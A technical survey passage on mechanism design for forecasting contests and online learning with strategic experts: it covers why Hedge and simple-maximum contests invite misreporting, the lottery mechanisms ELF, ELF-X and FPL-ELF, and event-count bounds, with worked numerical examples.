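Suppose a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that customers will prefer the terser of two summaries. If they do, she will know exactly what kind of customers they are and will judge every later pair perfectly, so each unit of her raw weight will keep its full value (V₁ = 1). If they don't, she will go on making mistakes, and each unit will shrink on average to V₀ = 0.9. Her best report is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.526, which leans towards the outcome that would make her a good judge. With a step size of 0.5, reporting this instead of her true belief raises her expected final raw weight by about 0.04%.

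A modest difference in accuracy can produce a much larger lie if it lasts. Suppose the rater expects a squared error of 0.1 per round after a 1 and 0.2 per round after a 0, for 50 more rounds, with a step size of 0.1. Her raw weight will then shrink by 1% per round after a 1 and 2% per round after a 0, so V₁ is about 1.66 times V₀. If her belief is 0.5, she should report 0.62.

Lowering the step size η in proportion to 1/√T, as in the standard regret bound, does not help, because the total movement of the weights over a run is of order ηT and so still grows with √T. With two experts, 10,000 rounds and the same two error rates, the ratio of V₁ to V₀ is about 4,000 at the start of the run, and an expert with a belief of 0.5 should report practically 1.

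Experts who want share face the same problem, but the lie can point the other way. Take two experts, a step size of 0.1 and an expert who believes 0.5. After an outcome of 1, she expects to outperform her rival for 50 rounds by 0.36 per round, as in the table above. After a 0, she expects the two of them to report identically, so their shares will stay where they are. The same rough approximation gives these best reports:

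| Her share now | Her expected share at the end, after a 1 | Her best report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 0.60 | about 0.60 |
| 0.8 | about 0.96 | about 0.19 |

The expert with the smaller share shifts her report towards the outcome that would let her catch up, because whatever share she has after that outcome will multiply. The leader would win comfortably after a 1 whatever she reported. The leader's score matters mainly if the outcome is 0, when she will be stuck with whatever share she has, so she reports as if a 0 were much more likely than she believes. Her misreport of about 0.31 is more than twenty times the largest in the earlier table, which used the same step size.

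Correlation in a rival's performance across rounds can give a forward-looking expert a reason to misreport, even if she learns nothing about her own performance. Komiyama and colleagues describe a case with two experts in which the rival's loss in round 1 will be either large or small. The first expert believes that if it is large, it will be large in every later round too, and that she has a chance of being selected only in that case. She should therefore choose the report with the lowest expected loss given that her rival does badly. If she thinks the event has a probability of 0.5 overall, but only 0.25 when her rival does badly, she should report 0.25.

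Her reasoning does not depend on the details of the update rule, so a better way of computing weights would not remove the incentive. Komiyama and colleagues use this case to explain why they assume belief independence even for their own algorithm. Under that assumption, the algorithm makes forward-looking experts exactly honest.

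## When only the final selection counts

Participants in forecasting competitions are final-selection experts, who care only about being chosen after the last round. The usual rule, which Frongillo and colleagues call the simple maximum, gives the prize to the expert with the highest total score over all the events. With squared error, that is the expert with the lowest total loss. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, chose its "superforecasters" this way, from the 2% of participants with the best scores.

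Reporting honestly minimizes an expert's expected loss, but to win she needs a lower actual loss than everyone else. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of a single event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win, even though only she reports the true probability. If she reported anything above 0.9 or below 0.1, she would have a 50% chance of winning.

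### Why variance pays

The same thing happens over many events. Suppose an expert forecasts 100 independent events and thinks each has a probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 for every event gives her an expected total loss of 21, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Reporting 0.8 instead raises the expected loss to 22 and the standard deviation to 2.7. In a large field, some expert will get lucky, so winning might take a total loss of 16 or less. Her honest reports achieve that only if at least 83 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 0.2%. Reports of 0.8 need only 80 events to happen, which has a probability of about 1.6%.

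As with Hedge, exaggerating slightly makes an expert's loss more variable but barely raises its average, so an expert who needs luck to win will always want to exaggerate a little.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed two forecasters predicting one event. Each forecaster earns a mixture of a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. In their model, a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. Someone who knows how much each forecaster cares about winning can correct for the exaggeration and recover good probabilities.

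Andrew Landgraf openly used such a strategy to win the 2017 March Machine Learning Mania, a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the American college basketball championship. In an interview reprinted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf describes modelling both the games and the forecasts that rivals were likely to submit, then simulating the tournament 10,000 times to find the entry that finished most often in the top five, the places that paid prizes. Landgraf estimated that honest probabilities had a 15% chance of winning a prize, compared with 25% for the optimised submission.

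The second figure is for a pair of entries, which the rules allowed, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gain. Michael Lopez, a co-winner of the 2014 contest, estimates in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* that submitting two entries that were identical except for backing opposite sides of the bracket in the final roughly doubled the chance of winning. Lopez also estimates that calling a single first-round upset with certainty would have raised the chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. One entrant in 2014 submitted the same forecasts several times with a different upset on each copy. One copy finished ahead of Lopez's team, which won only because Kaggle disqualified the entrant.

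Lopez suggests scoring predicted margins of victory instead, so that betting on an upset is less obviously attractive, but this would not remove the problem. Witkowski and colleagues consider three experts who know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them instead reports slightly less than 0.5, she comes closest whenever the quantity falls below her report, which is almost half the time.

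Gambling is even easier when the questions are related. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a language model that forecasts American politics in 2025 using only what people knew in 2023. The model could pick one winner of the 2024 presidential election and base all its other forecasts on that guess. Half the time it would do very well, so it would have a much better chance of topping a leaderboard than a calibrated model.

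Even when experts report honestly, picking the one with the highest score is not a very good way to find the best expert in a large field. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with many contestants of varying accuracy and found that the winner was less likely to be among the best few forecasters than one would expect.

### More events do not guarantee honesty

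Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that honesty is not always best in the long run, and that the best expert in the field may be the one who misreports. Aldous had thought that honesty was best in the long run, which was a common view.

In their counterexample, one expert knows the true probability of every event and her rivals know nothing. Suppose the probability is always 0.9 or 0.1, and the rivals always report 0.5, for a loss of 0.25 per event. If the expert is honest, she beats them as long as fewer than 30% of the events go against her. If she moves halfway towards them and reports 0.7 or 0.3, she beats them as long as fewer than 40% do. So she wins by hedging whenever she would win by being honest, and in some other cases too. This remains true however many events there are, and the best hedge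 does not shrink as the number of events grows.

The gain gets smaller with more events, though. With 32 events, an honest expert already has only about a 0.08% chance of losing, so hedging can barely help her. Hedging matters much more to an expert with a narrow lead. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 or 0.4, there are 100 events and the rivals still report 0.5. Moving her reports to 0.55 or 0.45 cuts her chance of losing from about 18% to about 6%.

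Monroe and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result, that two experts will both report approximately honestly if each is sufficiently unsure about the events, the other's reports and which of them is better. They expect this to apply mainly to contests of moderate length, because in a very long one the better expert builds too large a lead for the other to have a realistic chance of winning.

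### A lottery for every event

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest can make honesty the only best strategy. A fixed number of events has finitely many possible sets of outcomes, so a report can have only finitely many patterns of wins and losses across them. Since there are infinitely many possible reports, some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. An expert whose true belief matches one of these reports has no reason to submit it rather than another with the same pattern.

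They therefore use lotteries. The Event Lotteries Forecasting mechanism, or ELF, works like this:

1. Every expert reports a probability for every event before the first event takes place.
2. After each event, the organiser calculates each expert's loss.
3. The organiser holds a lottery for a single point. An expert's chance of winning it is (1/N) × (1 + the others' average loss − her own loss).
4. After the last event, the expert with the most points wins the prize. The organiser breaks ties at random.

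Witkowski and colleagues introduced this rule as ELF in 2018. In a later paper, they call it I-ELF and use the name ELF for a variant with only one draw. Frongillo and colleagues keep the original name for the version with points.

The formula in step 3 adapts a payment rule from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), under which each forecaster receives her own score minus the average of the others' scores. The chances add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and 2/N. They equal the shares that the Weighted-Score Update would produce in one round, starting from equal shares, if its step size could be N/(N − 1).

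Alice does much better under this rule:

| Expert and report | Chance of the point if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 0.5 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Bob, 0.9 | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie, 0.1 | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

If Alice reported 1 instead, her average chance would fall to 30.3%.

As under the Weighted-Score Update, an expert's chance of winning the point is a decreasing linear function of her own loss, so honest reporting maximises it. Any increase in her chance lowers each rival's chance by the same amount. She can't gain by accepting a worse average in return for more variance, because the lottery awards one point however well she did. Another point can never lose her the prize and may win it for her, so she wants the best possible chance in every lottery.

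This last step requires belief independence, since otherwise a point might be worth more to the expert after one outcome than after the other. The organiser should also keep the lottery results secret until all the reports are in, because an expert who knew she had fallen too far behind would gain nothing from honesty.

The variant with one draw does not need belief independence. It averages each expert's chances over all the events, then holds a single lottery for the prize. But no expert's chance can exceed 2/N, so with 100 experts even a perfect forecaster would have at most a 2% chance of winning. Counting points over many separate lotteries instead lets a more accurate expert's advantage accumulate.

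### How many events ELF needs

Frongillo and colleagues measure accuracy by the average squared distance between an expert's beliefs and the true probabilities. They ask how many events a contest needs in order to pick an expert whose accuracy is within ε of the best, except with probability φ. The original analysis of ELF by Witkowski and colleagues gives a sufficient number of

2(N − 1)²/ε² × ln(4(N − 1)/φ)

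which grows roughly with the square of the number of experts. Their proof allows for as much random variation in an expert's points as if she had an even chance in each lottery. In fact, her chance is at most 2/N, so her total varies much less. Frongillo and colleagues take this into account and reduce the number to

5(N − 1)/ε² × ln(4(N − 1)/φ)

For comparison, the simple maximum needs at most 2 ln(N/φ)/ε² events if everyone is honest. With 100 experts, ε = 0.1 and φ = 0.05, the formulas give:

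| Contest | Sufficient number of events |
|---|---|
| ELF, original bound | 17.6 million |
| ELF, improved bound | 444,000 |
| Simple maximum with honest experts | 1,520 |

These are upper bounds, so ELF might need fewer. A rough calculation suggests that the improved figure is close to what ELF needs in a hard case. If 99 experts are all 0.1 less accurate than the best one, she has about a 1.1% chance of winning each lottery and each of the others has about a 1.0% chance. She then needs around 200,000 lotteries to be ahead of all 99 with 95% probability.

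Frongillo and colleagues also prove a lower bound of (N/4) ln N events for large N. They imagine one expert who is always certain and right, and N − 1 who are always certain and wrong. Even then, she has only a 2/N chance of winning each point. For 100 experts, the formula gives 115 events. Over that many events she can expect 2.3 points, but there is about a 94% chance that at least one of the others gets four or more. The lower bound confirms that the number of events ELF needs must grow at least in proportion to N ln N, and Frongillo and colleagues extend it to a wider class of symmetric, truthful contests that award one point per event. But the bound does not depend on ε, and at 115 events it is far below the upper bound.

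ELF is impractical for big contests because the number of events it needs grows quickly with the number of experts. Going from 100 experts to 200 raises the improved bound to about 963,000 events, but adds only about 140 to the requirement for the simple maximum with honest experts. For the 442 entrants in the 2017 Kaggle contest, the improved ELF bound is about 2.3 million. Frongillo and colleagues compare such numbers with the contest's 2,278 events, one for each possible pairing of 68 teams, but Lopez notes that the tournament scores only 63 games. Frongillo and colleagues show that contests based on slowly changing weights need a number of events that grows only with ln N, if the organiser accepts approximate truthfulness. Komiyama and colleagues have since adapted the lotteries to select an expert in every round.

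### Deciding whether to hire one expert

A client who wants to hire a forecaster may have only one candidate and one event to judge her by. Deb, Pai and Said (2018) study this problem in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*. Their main example is a politician looking for an election forecaster. The candidate is equally likely to be good or weak, and only she knows which. In each period before the election, she privately receives a signal that points to one of two outcomes. A good expert's signals are right more often. She reports each signal as it arrives, truthfully or not. After the election, the client decides whether to hire her by a rule he announced at the start. He wants to hire her only if she is good, but she wants the job even if she is weak.

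Suppose each expert receives three signals, and the election reveals which were right. A good expert's signals are right 90% of the time and a weak expert's 60%. (Deb and colleagues also allow the result to be a noisy guide.) If the client could see the signals, he would hire only an expert with three correct ones. A good expert would then have a 73% chance of being hired and a weak one a 22% chance. Two correct signals would not be enough, because weak experts get exactly two right more often than good ones do.

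This rule works less well once the expert controls the reports. Suppose her first signal points to a win for the governor and her second to a loss. If she reports both, she can't have three correct reports, so she repeats "win". Every expert will repeat her first report, so the client receives three copies of the first signal. He now hires good experts 90% of the time and weak ones 60% of the time, a difference of 30 percentage points instead of 51.

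Deb and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule can both elicit honest reports from a good expert and make use of them only if it amounts to judging a single prediction made on a chosen date. The client asks which outcome she thinks is more likely on that date and hires her if she is right. The reasoning starts with her last report. If one report guaranteed her the job whatever the result, she would always send it, and she would never send one that guaranteed rejection if she had an alternative. So a last report that makes any difference must be a bet on the election. She will bet on the outcome that is more likely given all her signals, even if her latest signal points the other way. Deb and colleagues extend this argument to earlier reports.

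The client still has to choose the date. With the same two kinds of expert, their chances of making the right prediction are:

| Signals received | Good expert | Weak expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 points |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 32.4 points |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 30.9 points |
| 9 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 26.6 points |
| 25 | almost 100% | 84.6% | 15.4 points |

Later predictions are more accurate, but they reveal less about the expert's ability, because weak experts eventually predict as well as strong ones. The client should therefore judge the prediction made after the third signal and ignore later ones. He does not need to commit to this rule in advance, because an equilibrium in which he decides afterwards gives the same result. The result also holds for many kinds of expert and signal, as long as the event has only two possible outcomes.

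A client willing to randomise can do slightly better. With three signals, he can let the expert choose between predicting after the second and waiting for the third. If she predicts early and is right, he hires her for certain. If she waits and is right, he hires her with probability 5/6. An expert whose first two signals agree has no reason to wait, since a third could not change her mind. An expert whose first two signals conflict can benefit from a third, and good experts have conflicting signals less often. Under this rule, the client hires 94.5% of good experts and 60% of weak ones, a difference of 34.5 percentage points.

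Early predictions also carry more weight when nobody designs the rule. In Smirnov and Starkov (2020), *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, a forecaster who cares about her reputation decides when to speak, and her earlier reports are more credible across a broad class of equilibria. Any forecast hurts her reputation in the short run, and a late one hurts it more, while silence gradually improves it.

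A client who consults an expert on many events might test whether she is calibrated, meaning that events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert can pass such a test while revealing less than she knows. For example, if half the events have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, she could report 0.5 every time and still be perfectly calibrated.

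All of these tests require the client to eventually observe the outcome. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, consider a judge who never observes the outcome and has only a rough private signal of the truth. She hears from an expert who knows the answer and a quack who knows nothing, and must choose between them. The paper's main application is a person comparing answers from two chatbots, one of which has access to the relevant information.

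Claims near the middle of the scale of possible answers are more likely to fit the judge's own information. If she tossed a coin whenever both claims seemed plausible, the speakers would therefore have a reason to move their claims towards the middle. In the best equilibrium, she tends to favour the more extreme claim, by just enough to remove that incentive. The expert then tells the truth, and the quack's claims have the same overall distribution as true answers. Favouring extreme claims encourages exaggeration under the simple maximum, but here it offsets the incentive to move towards the middle. This equilibrium requires the judge to break ties in exactly the right way.

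## Slow-moving weights keep far-sighted experts nearly honest

Under the simple maximum, a slightly better score doesn't help a trailing expert unless it puts her in first place, so she gambles. She would have much less reason to gamble if every improvement in her score raised her chance of selection a little. Frongillo and colleagues show that a standard family of online learning algorithms has this property and keeps every forward-looking expert close to honest, whichever future rounds she cares about.

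The family is called Follow the Regularized Leader. Give each expert a score of 1 minus her squared error in each round, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the experts' total scores so far. Before each round, the algorithm chooses the shares that maximise

η(π₁S₁ + π₂S₂ + …) − R(π)

The first part alone would give everything to the leader, as the simple maximum does. The regulariser, R, penalises uneven shares. A common choice is the sum of π ln π over all experts. With two experts, this is −0.69 when they have equal shares and 0 when one has everything.

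Suppose the totals are 80 and 79 and the step size is 0.1. Giving the leader all the weight, instead of half, raises the first part by only 0.05 and the penalty by 0.69. The best compromise gives her 52.5%. In general, the solution is

πᵢ = exp(ηSᵢ) / (exp(ηS₁) + exp(ηS₂) + …)

which is Hedge. (Frongillo and colleagues call it Multiplicative Weights, but they mean this exponential version and not the linear one.)

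### The best report when everything else is known

Take an expert who cares about her share in one later round. Suppose for now that she knows every report and outcome up to that round, except the outcome of round t, for which she is choosing her report. A small improvement in her score raises her final share by ηπ(1 − π) times the improvement, where π is that final share. Let V₁ be the value of π(1 − π) if the outcome of round t is 1, and V₀ its value if the outcome is 0. Her best report then has the same form as before:

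p = bV₁ / (bV₁ + (1 − b)V₀)

If V₁ and V₀ were equal, she would report her belief. They can differ only slightly, because one outcome changes any expert's total score by at most 1, and Hedge multiplies the totals by a small step size η. Frongillo and colleagues show that the ratio V₁/V₀ must lie between exp(−3η) and exp(3η). With η = 0.01, an extra point is worth at most about 3% more after one outcome than after the other, however many rounds remain. The simple maximum has no such limit, because a point can decide who wins the prize after one outcome and be worthless after the other.

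From this ratio, Frongillo and colleagues conclude that the best report is within 3η + 9η² of the belief, which they round up to 4η. They state the result for all step sizes below 1/4, but the rounding is valid only for step sizes up to 1/9. The result is still correct because the formula implies a tighter limit. The odds of the report, p/(1 − p), equal the odds of the belief multiplied by V₁/V₀, so the log odds move by at most 3η. A probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log odds, so the best report is within 0.75η of the belief.

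In practice it is usually even closer. The table gives the best report for an expert who has a belief of 0.7 and faces one rival who reports 0.4, with a step size of 0.1.

| Her position apart from this round | Final share | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points behind | about 10% | 0.710 |
| Level | about 50% | 0.700 |
| 22 points ahead | about 90% | 0.690 |

She exaggerates when she is behind and moves towards her rival when she is ahead, as she would under the simple maximum. But the first of these misreports raises her expected share by only about one millionth.

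### Uncertainty about the other rounds

The expert does not know how the other rounds will turn out. For each possible combination of their outcomes, a curve shows her expected share for every report she could make in round t. When the step size is below 1/4, each curve has a single peak, within 4η of her belief. The peaks are in different places because she would exaggerate if the other rounds went badly and hold back if they went well. She has to choose a single report, so she maximises the average of the curves, weighted by how likely she thinks each combination is.

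Suppose her belief is 0.7, the step size is 0.01 and she is considering a report of 0.78. Every curve peaks at 0.74 or below, so lowering her report to 0.74 gives a higher value on every curve, and so it also raises the average. This holds whatever her rivals report, so a report of 0.78 is strictly dominated.

If she cares about several later rounds, each adds another set of curves with peaks in the same range. The argument still holds when these sets are added together with nonnegative coefficients. The result therefore covers every forward-looking expert, including one whose priorities change over time. If the step size η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η from her belief is strictly dominated. At least one report is always undominated, because her expected payoff is continuous in her reports and so has a maximum.

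How much this rules out depends on the number of rounds. For ten experts and a step size of √(ln N / T), the limits are:

| Rounds | Step size | Published limit, 4η | Tighter limit, 0.75η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.152 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With 100 rounds, the published limit says very little. An expert who believes 0.7 could report anything from about 0.09 to 1.

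### Belief regret

Frongillo and colleagues use the limit to bound belief regret. Measured against the experts' reports, the regret of Hedge is at most 2ηT + (ln N)/η by a standard result. Misreports of up to 4η can add at most 8ηT to this, which gives

belief regret ≤ 10ηT + (ln N)/η

and a step size of √(ln N / 10T) makes this 2√(10T ln N). That is about 3.2 times the bound for the Weighted-Score Update with myopic experts, and it grows at the same rate. This was the first no-regret guarantee for forward-looking experts.

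With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 960, or about 0.096 per round. With 100 rounds, it is 0.96 per round, far worse than always forecasting 0.5. Using the tighter limit of 0.75η in the same calculation lowers the bound for 10,000 rounds to about 0.057 per round.

The guarantee requires only that experts avoid dominated reports. They do not have to predict their rivals or reach an equilibrium, and Frongillo and colleagues do not claim that experts will find their best reports. An expert who picked at random from the undominated reports would meet the requirement.

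### Small lies and small gains

The belief regret bound relies on Hedge limiting how far an expert's report can be from their belief. Limiting only the gain from lying would not be enough, because selecting experts mostly at random can make that gain tiny without making the best lie any smaller. The limit on distance also implies a small gain from lying when the selection probabilities change continuously with the reports, as they do under Hedge.

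However, a report can be strictly dominated by a very small margin, so the incentive to report honestly can be as weak as under the Weighted-Score Update. For an expert who holds half the weight, with a step size of 0.015 and 10,000 rounds, misreporting by 0.1 in a single round lowers her expected final share by about 0.00004. Doing so in every round would lower her final share from 50% to roughly 18%.

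A smaller step size gives experts less reason to spend effort looking for the best misreport, but the algorithm then takes longer to identify the best expert. Frongillo and colleagues leave open how small the step size must be before experts stop looking.

### Choosing a contest winner

Hedge can also run a forecasting competition. The organiser applies the formula once, to the total scores over all the events, and draws the winner at random using the resulting shares. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, with a step size of ε/40, the winner's accuracy is within ε of the best, except with probability φ, if the number of events is at least

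200 ln(2N/φ) / ε²

For ε = 0.1 and φ = 0.05, these numbers of events are sufficient for Hedge, the lottery mechanism (ELF) and the simple maximum:

| Forecasters | ELF | Hedge | Simple maximum, if everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 444,000 | 166,000 | 1,520 |
| 442 | 2.3 million | 196,000 | 1,820 |
| 10,000 | 68 million | 258,000 | 2,440 |

The ELF column uses the formula in the published theorem. The proof in the appendix supports only a weaker version, which would raise the first figure to about 1.5 million.

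Frongillo and colleagues also prove that any method needs on the order of ln N / ε² events, even if the organiser knows everyone's true beliefs. They conclude that strategic behaviour raises the number of events needed by at most a constant factor. But that factor is large. Hedge needs about a hundred times as many events as the simple maximum does with honest experts. For the 2017 Kaggle contest, with 442 entrants and at most 2,278 events, the theorem guarantees only that the winner's accuracy is within 0.93 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

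Part of this comes from slack in the proof. With the limit of 0.75η, the same argument allows a larger step size and needs about 31,000 events for 100 forecasters. The rest reflects a difficulty with short contests. With 100 forecasters, 100 events and the recommended step size of 0.0025, someone who finished ten points ahead of everybody else would have a 1.03% chance of winning, compared with just under 1% for each of the others. Forecasters in such a contest would have little to gain from either gambling or forecasting well.

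### Adding noise, and choosing several experts

Follow the Perturbed Leader is another way to soften the simple maximum. It adds random noise to every total and chooses whoever then comes first. Frongillo and colleagues show that it keeps experts approximately truthful when the noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink by the same factor with each additional point. Their proof does not work for normally distributed noise, whose tails shrink faster and faster. With normal noise, the further behind an expert is, the more a point gained after a lucky outcome is worth relative to one after an unlucky outcome, so her reason to gamble keeps growing.

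Omid Sadeghi and Maryam Fazel extend this method to choosing several experts at once in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*. Many competitions reward a group, such as the top eight entrants in Kaggle's 2023 basketball contest. Sadeghi and Fazel add noise to each person's total loss and choose the k people with the lowest noisy totals. Applying the Weighted-Score Update with every possible group as a single expert would be impractical, because there are more than 75 million ways to choose five people from 100.

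If the algorithm uses Laplace noise multiplied by a factor s, an expert's best report is within 2/(s − 2) of her belief. Sadeghi and Fazel prove this bound for experts who care about the next round and remark that the same argument covers any mix of later rounds. A larger s has the same effect as a smaller step size in Hedge. With s set to √(T / ln(N/k)), belief regret is of order √(T ln(N/k)) when the algorithm's performance is the average over the experts it chooses.

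Sadeghi and Fazel tested the method on forecasts of 284 National Football League games, choosing five people from groups of 20 or 100. For contests of these sizes, the formula allows misreports of up to about 0.16 and 0.26, respectively. They simulated misreporting by adding random errors within these limits to the real forecasts. The test therefore shows how the algorithm performs when reports are inaccurate, but not how people would respond to its incentives.

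The second algorithm fills the k places one by one, using a separate copy of the Weighted-Score Update for each. It also works when a team does well if any one of its members does, but its regret is then measured against only a fraction (at least 63%) of what the best fixed team achieves. The algorithm makes experts exactly honest, but only if they care about the next round alone. Its regret is of order √(kT ln N), about √k times larger than with the first method.

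Sadeghi and Fazel also state that the noisy method works under bandit feedback, citing a known regret bound, but they do not prove that experts stay approximately truthful in that setting. Komiyama and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier result, even an approximate one, for forward-looking experts under bandit feedback. A separate proof would be useful because the argument for approximate truthfulness relies on a single round changing an expert's estimated total loss only slightly. Bandit algorithms usually divide the selected expert's loss by her chance of selection, which can change that total by much more than 1.

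### When one outcome carries information about others

The averaging step assumes that an expert can learn nothing about this round from the outcomes of other rounds. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) relax this assumption in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*. Each event can belong to a block of up to g events correlated in any way, as long as the outcomes of all events outside the block change the event's probability by less than a small amount d. Their example is American elections, where races are strongly correlated within a state and weakly correlated between states. Under these conditions, Hedge keeps reports within 4gη + d of beliefs if the step size η is below 1/(4g).

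Choosing a good forecaster now takes at most 400g² ln(8N/φ)/ε² events, with d no larger than ε/20. For 100 forecasters and the same targets as before, that is 387,000 events when g is 1 and 9.7 million when g is 5.

Some kinds of correlation make the task impossible. Suppose one coin toss decides whether all events have probability 1/4 or all have probability 3/4. Before the toss, the correct forecast for each event is 1/2. But a forecaster who reports 1/2 will almost certainly lose to one who always reports 1/4 or one who always reports 3/4, however many events there are. The rater who expected one outcome to reveal what kind of customers she had was in a similar position. If one result affects her prospects for the next 50 rounds, g is at least 51, and the theorem applies only to step sizes below about 0.005.

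### Rivals who respond

Frongillo and colleagues' model also has experts with immutable beliefs, who treat their rivals' reports as fixed numbers, but the proof seems to work under a weaker assumption. Even if a rival's report carries information about the outcome of the same round, each total score still changes by at most 1, so the limit should stay the same.

A rival who reacts in later rounds is a bigger problem. Frongillo and colleagues conjecture that their result would still hold if experts could base their reports on what others had done earlier. The result cannot hold for every possible plan. Suppose a rival will forecast badly for the rest of the run if the expert reports exactly 0.9 in round 1, and well otherwise. In a long run, 0.9 could then be her best report even if her belief is 0.5, so it is not dominated. An extension would have to exclude such plans, perhaps because they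 are against the rival's own interests, although two experts who had agreed to help each other might well follow one.

The theorems are also limited to squared error and events with two outcomes. Frongillo and colleagues expect them to hold for other proper losses that are sufficiently curved and do not change too steeply, but Komiyama and colleagues note that it is not obvious how to extend them to more than two outcomes. The choice of regulariser matters too, because another common one, half the sum of the squared shares, can reduce a trailing expert's share to exactly zero. An extra point may then help her after one outcome but not the other, which is also the problem with the simple maximum.

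## Per-round lotteries that make far-sighted experts exactly honest

Under Hedge, a forward-looking expert still has a slight reason to misreport, because an extra point of score can be worth a little more to her after one outcome than after the other. The lottery contest ELF avoids this by turning each expert's score into a chance of winning a single point. Freeman and colleagues use such a contest for online learning by running the whole contest on the rounds so far before every round and selecting the winner.

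Each past round then becomes a separate lottery. An expert's chance of winning it falls linearly as her loss rises, and the standings depend only on the lottery results. If an expert wants to be selected in round 40, her report in round 12 can help her only by changing her chance of winning lottery 12. Winning that lottery may matter a great deal if the others leave her close to the lead, and not at all if they leave her far behind. But under belief independence, she believes the outcome of round 12 is unrelated to the results of the other lotteries, so she expects a win to be worth the same after either outcome. She should therefore maximize her chance of winning, which she does by reporting her belief.

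This argument does not depend on the number 40, so the same report is best for round 13, for the final selection and for any mix of later rounds. The Weighted-Score Update lacks this property because a good result in round 12 also changes how much share an expert can gain or lose in round 13.

### Why ELF itself does not learn

ELF sets an expert's chance of winning each point by comparing her loss with the others' average loss. Suppose there are two experts who always report 0 or 1 and always disagree. In every round, one has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, so their chances are 100% and 0%. The algorithm therefore selects whoever has been right more often, which makes it the same as Follow the Leader, the online version of the simple maximum.

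Some sequences of outcomes can make Follow the Leader fail badly. If the first expert is wrong in every odd round and the second in every even round, they are tied before each odd round, so the algorithm picks one at random and has an expected loss of 0.5. Before each even round the second expert is one point ahead, so the algorithm picks him and has a loss of 1. Its average loss is 0.75 per round, while each expert's is 0.5. The regret is T/4, or 2,500 after 10,000 rounds.

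Freeman and colleagues fix this with a small change, and call the result ELF-X. They compare each expert with the average of all the experts, including herself:

chance of the point = (1/N) × (1 + average loss of all experts − her own loss)

The two experts' chances are now 75% and 25%, and with N experts, no expert's chance is below 1/N². In the alternating sequence, the second expert still has a slightly better record before each even round, but randomness from the earlier lotteries increasingly obscures this advantage. By a rough calculation, the regret is about 0.23√T, or 23 after 10,000 rounds.

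The proof that ELF-X is truthful follows the one for ELF. With squared error, a misreport lowers an expert's chance of winning that round's lottery by (1/N)(1 − 1/N)(p − b)² and raises each rival's chance by (p − b)²/N². Neither change can help her get selected, whoever wins the other lotteries.

The incentive to report honestly is no stronger than before. With two equally good experts and a selection after 100 rounds, misreporting by 0.1 in one round lowers an expert's chance of selection by about 0.0002. The penalty is almost the same under the Weighted-Score Update, but there it applies only to an expert who is trying to be selected in the next round.

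### Tests on football forecasts

FiveThirtyEight's football contest had more than 15,000 participants in each of the 2018–19 and 2019–20 seasons, but only 302 and 375 of them, respectively, forecast all 267 games. For each group size, Freeman and colleagues drew ten random groups from these forecasters and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group.

ELF-X's regret seemed to grow more slowly than the number of games, most clearly in groups of five. But it was higher than the Weighted-Score Update's regret on the same forecasts, especially in large groups. This may be because the lotteries award so few points. With 100 forecasters and 267 games, a typical forecaster would win fewer than three points in a season, so the standings would mostly reflect luck.

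A simulation with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds shows the same slowness. The event had a probability of 0.4 in the first half and 0.6 in the second. One third of the experts drew their beliefs at random between 0 and 0.7, another third between 0.3 and 1, and the rest between 0 and 1. The first group was the best in the first half, but ELF-X was slower than the other algorithms to favour it. By the halfway point, an expert in the first group could expect about 25 points, only 1.5 more than an expert in the second group, while chance alone typically changed an expert's total by 5. When the probability changed, ELF-X briefly did better than the other algorithms because it had favoured the first group less strongly.

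ELF-X also came out ahead when the algorithms averaged the reports instead of selecting one. Freeman and colleagues do not explain this result, but it probably comes from the design of the simulation. The average of all 50 beliefs is close to 0.5, which has an expected squared error of about 0.25, while even the better groups of experts have an expected error of about 0.31 over the whole run. An algorithm that keeps its shares nearly equal benefits from this without learning much.

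Freeman and colleagues could not prove that ELF-X is no-regret. Five years later, Komiyama and colleagues proved the no-regret property, but for a lottery with different rules.

### FPL-ELF, step by step

Their algorithm is called FPL-ELF. Its lotteries award "sad points", which count against an expert. Before each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a tie-breaker for every expert, a random number between −1/(4N) and 1/(4N).
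2. For each earlier round, it picks one expert uniformly at random as the candidate.
3. It gives the candidate a sad point for that round with probability ½ + ¼ℓ, where ℓ is her loss in that round. Nobody else can receive a sad point for it.
4. It adds up each expert's sad points and tie-breaker, and selects the expert with the lowest total.

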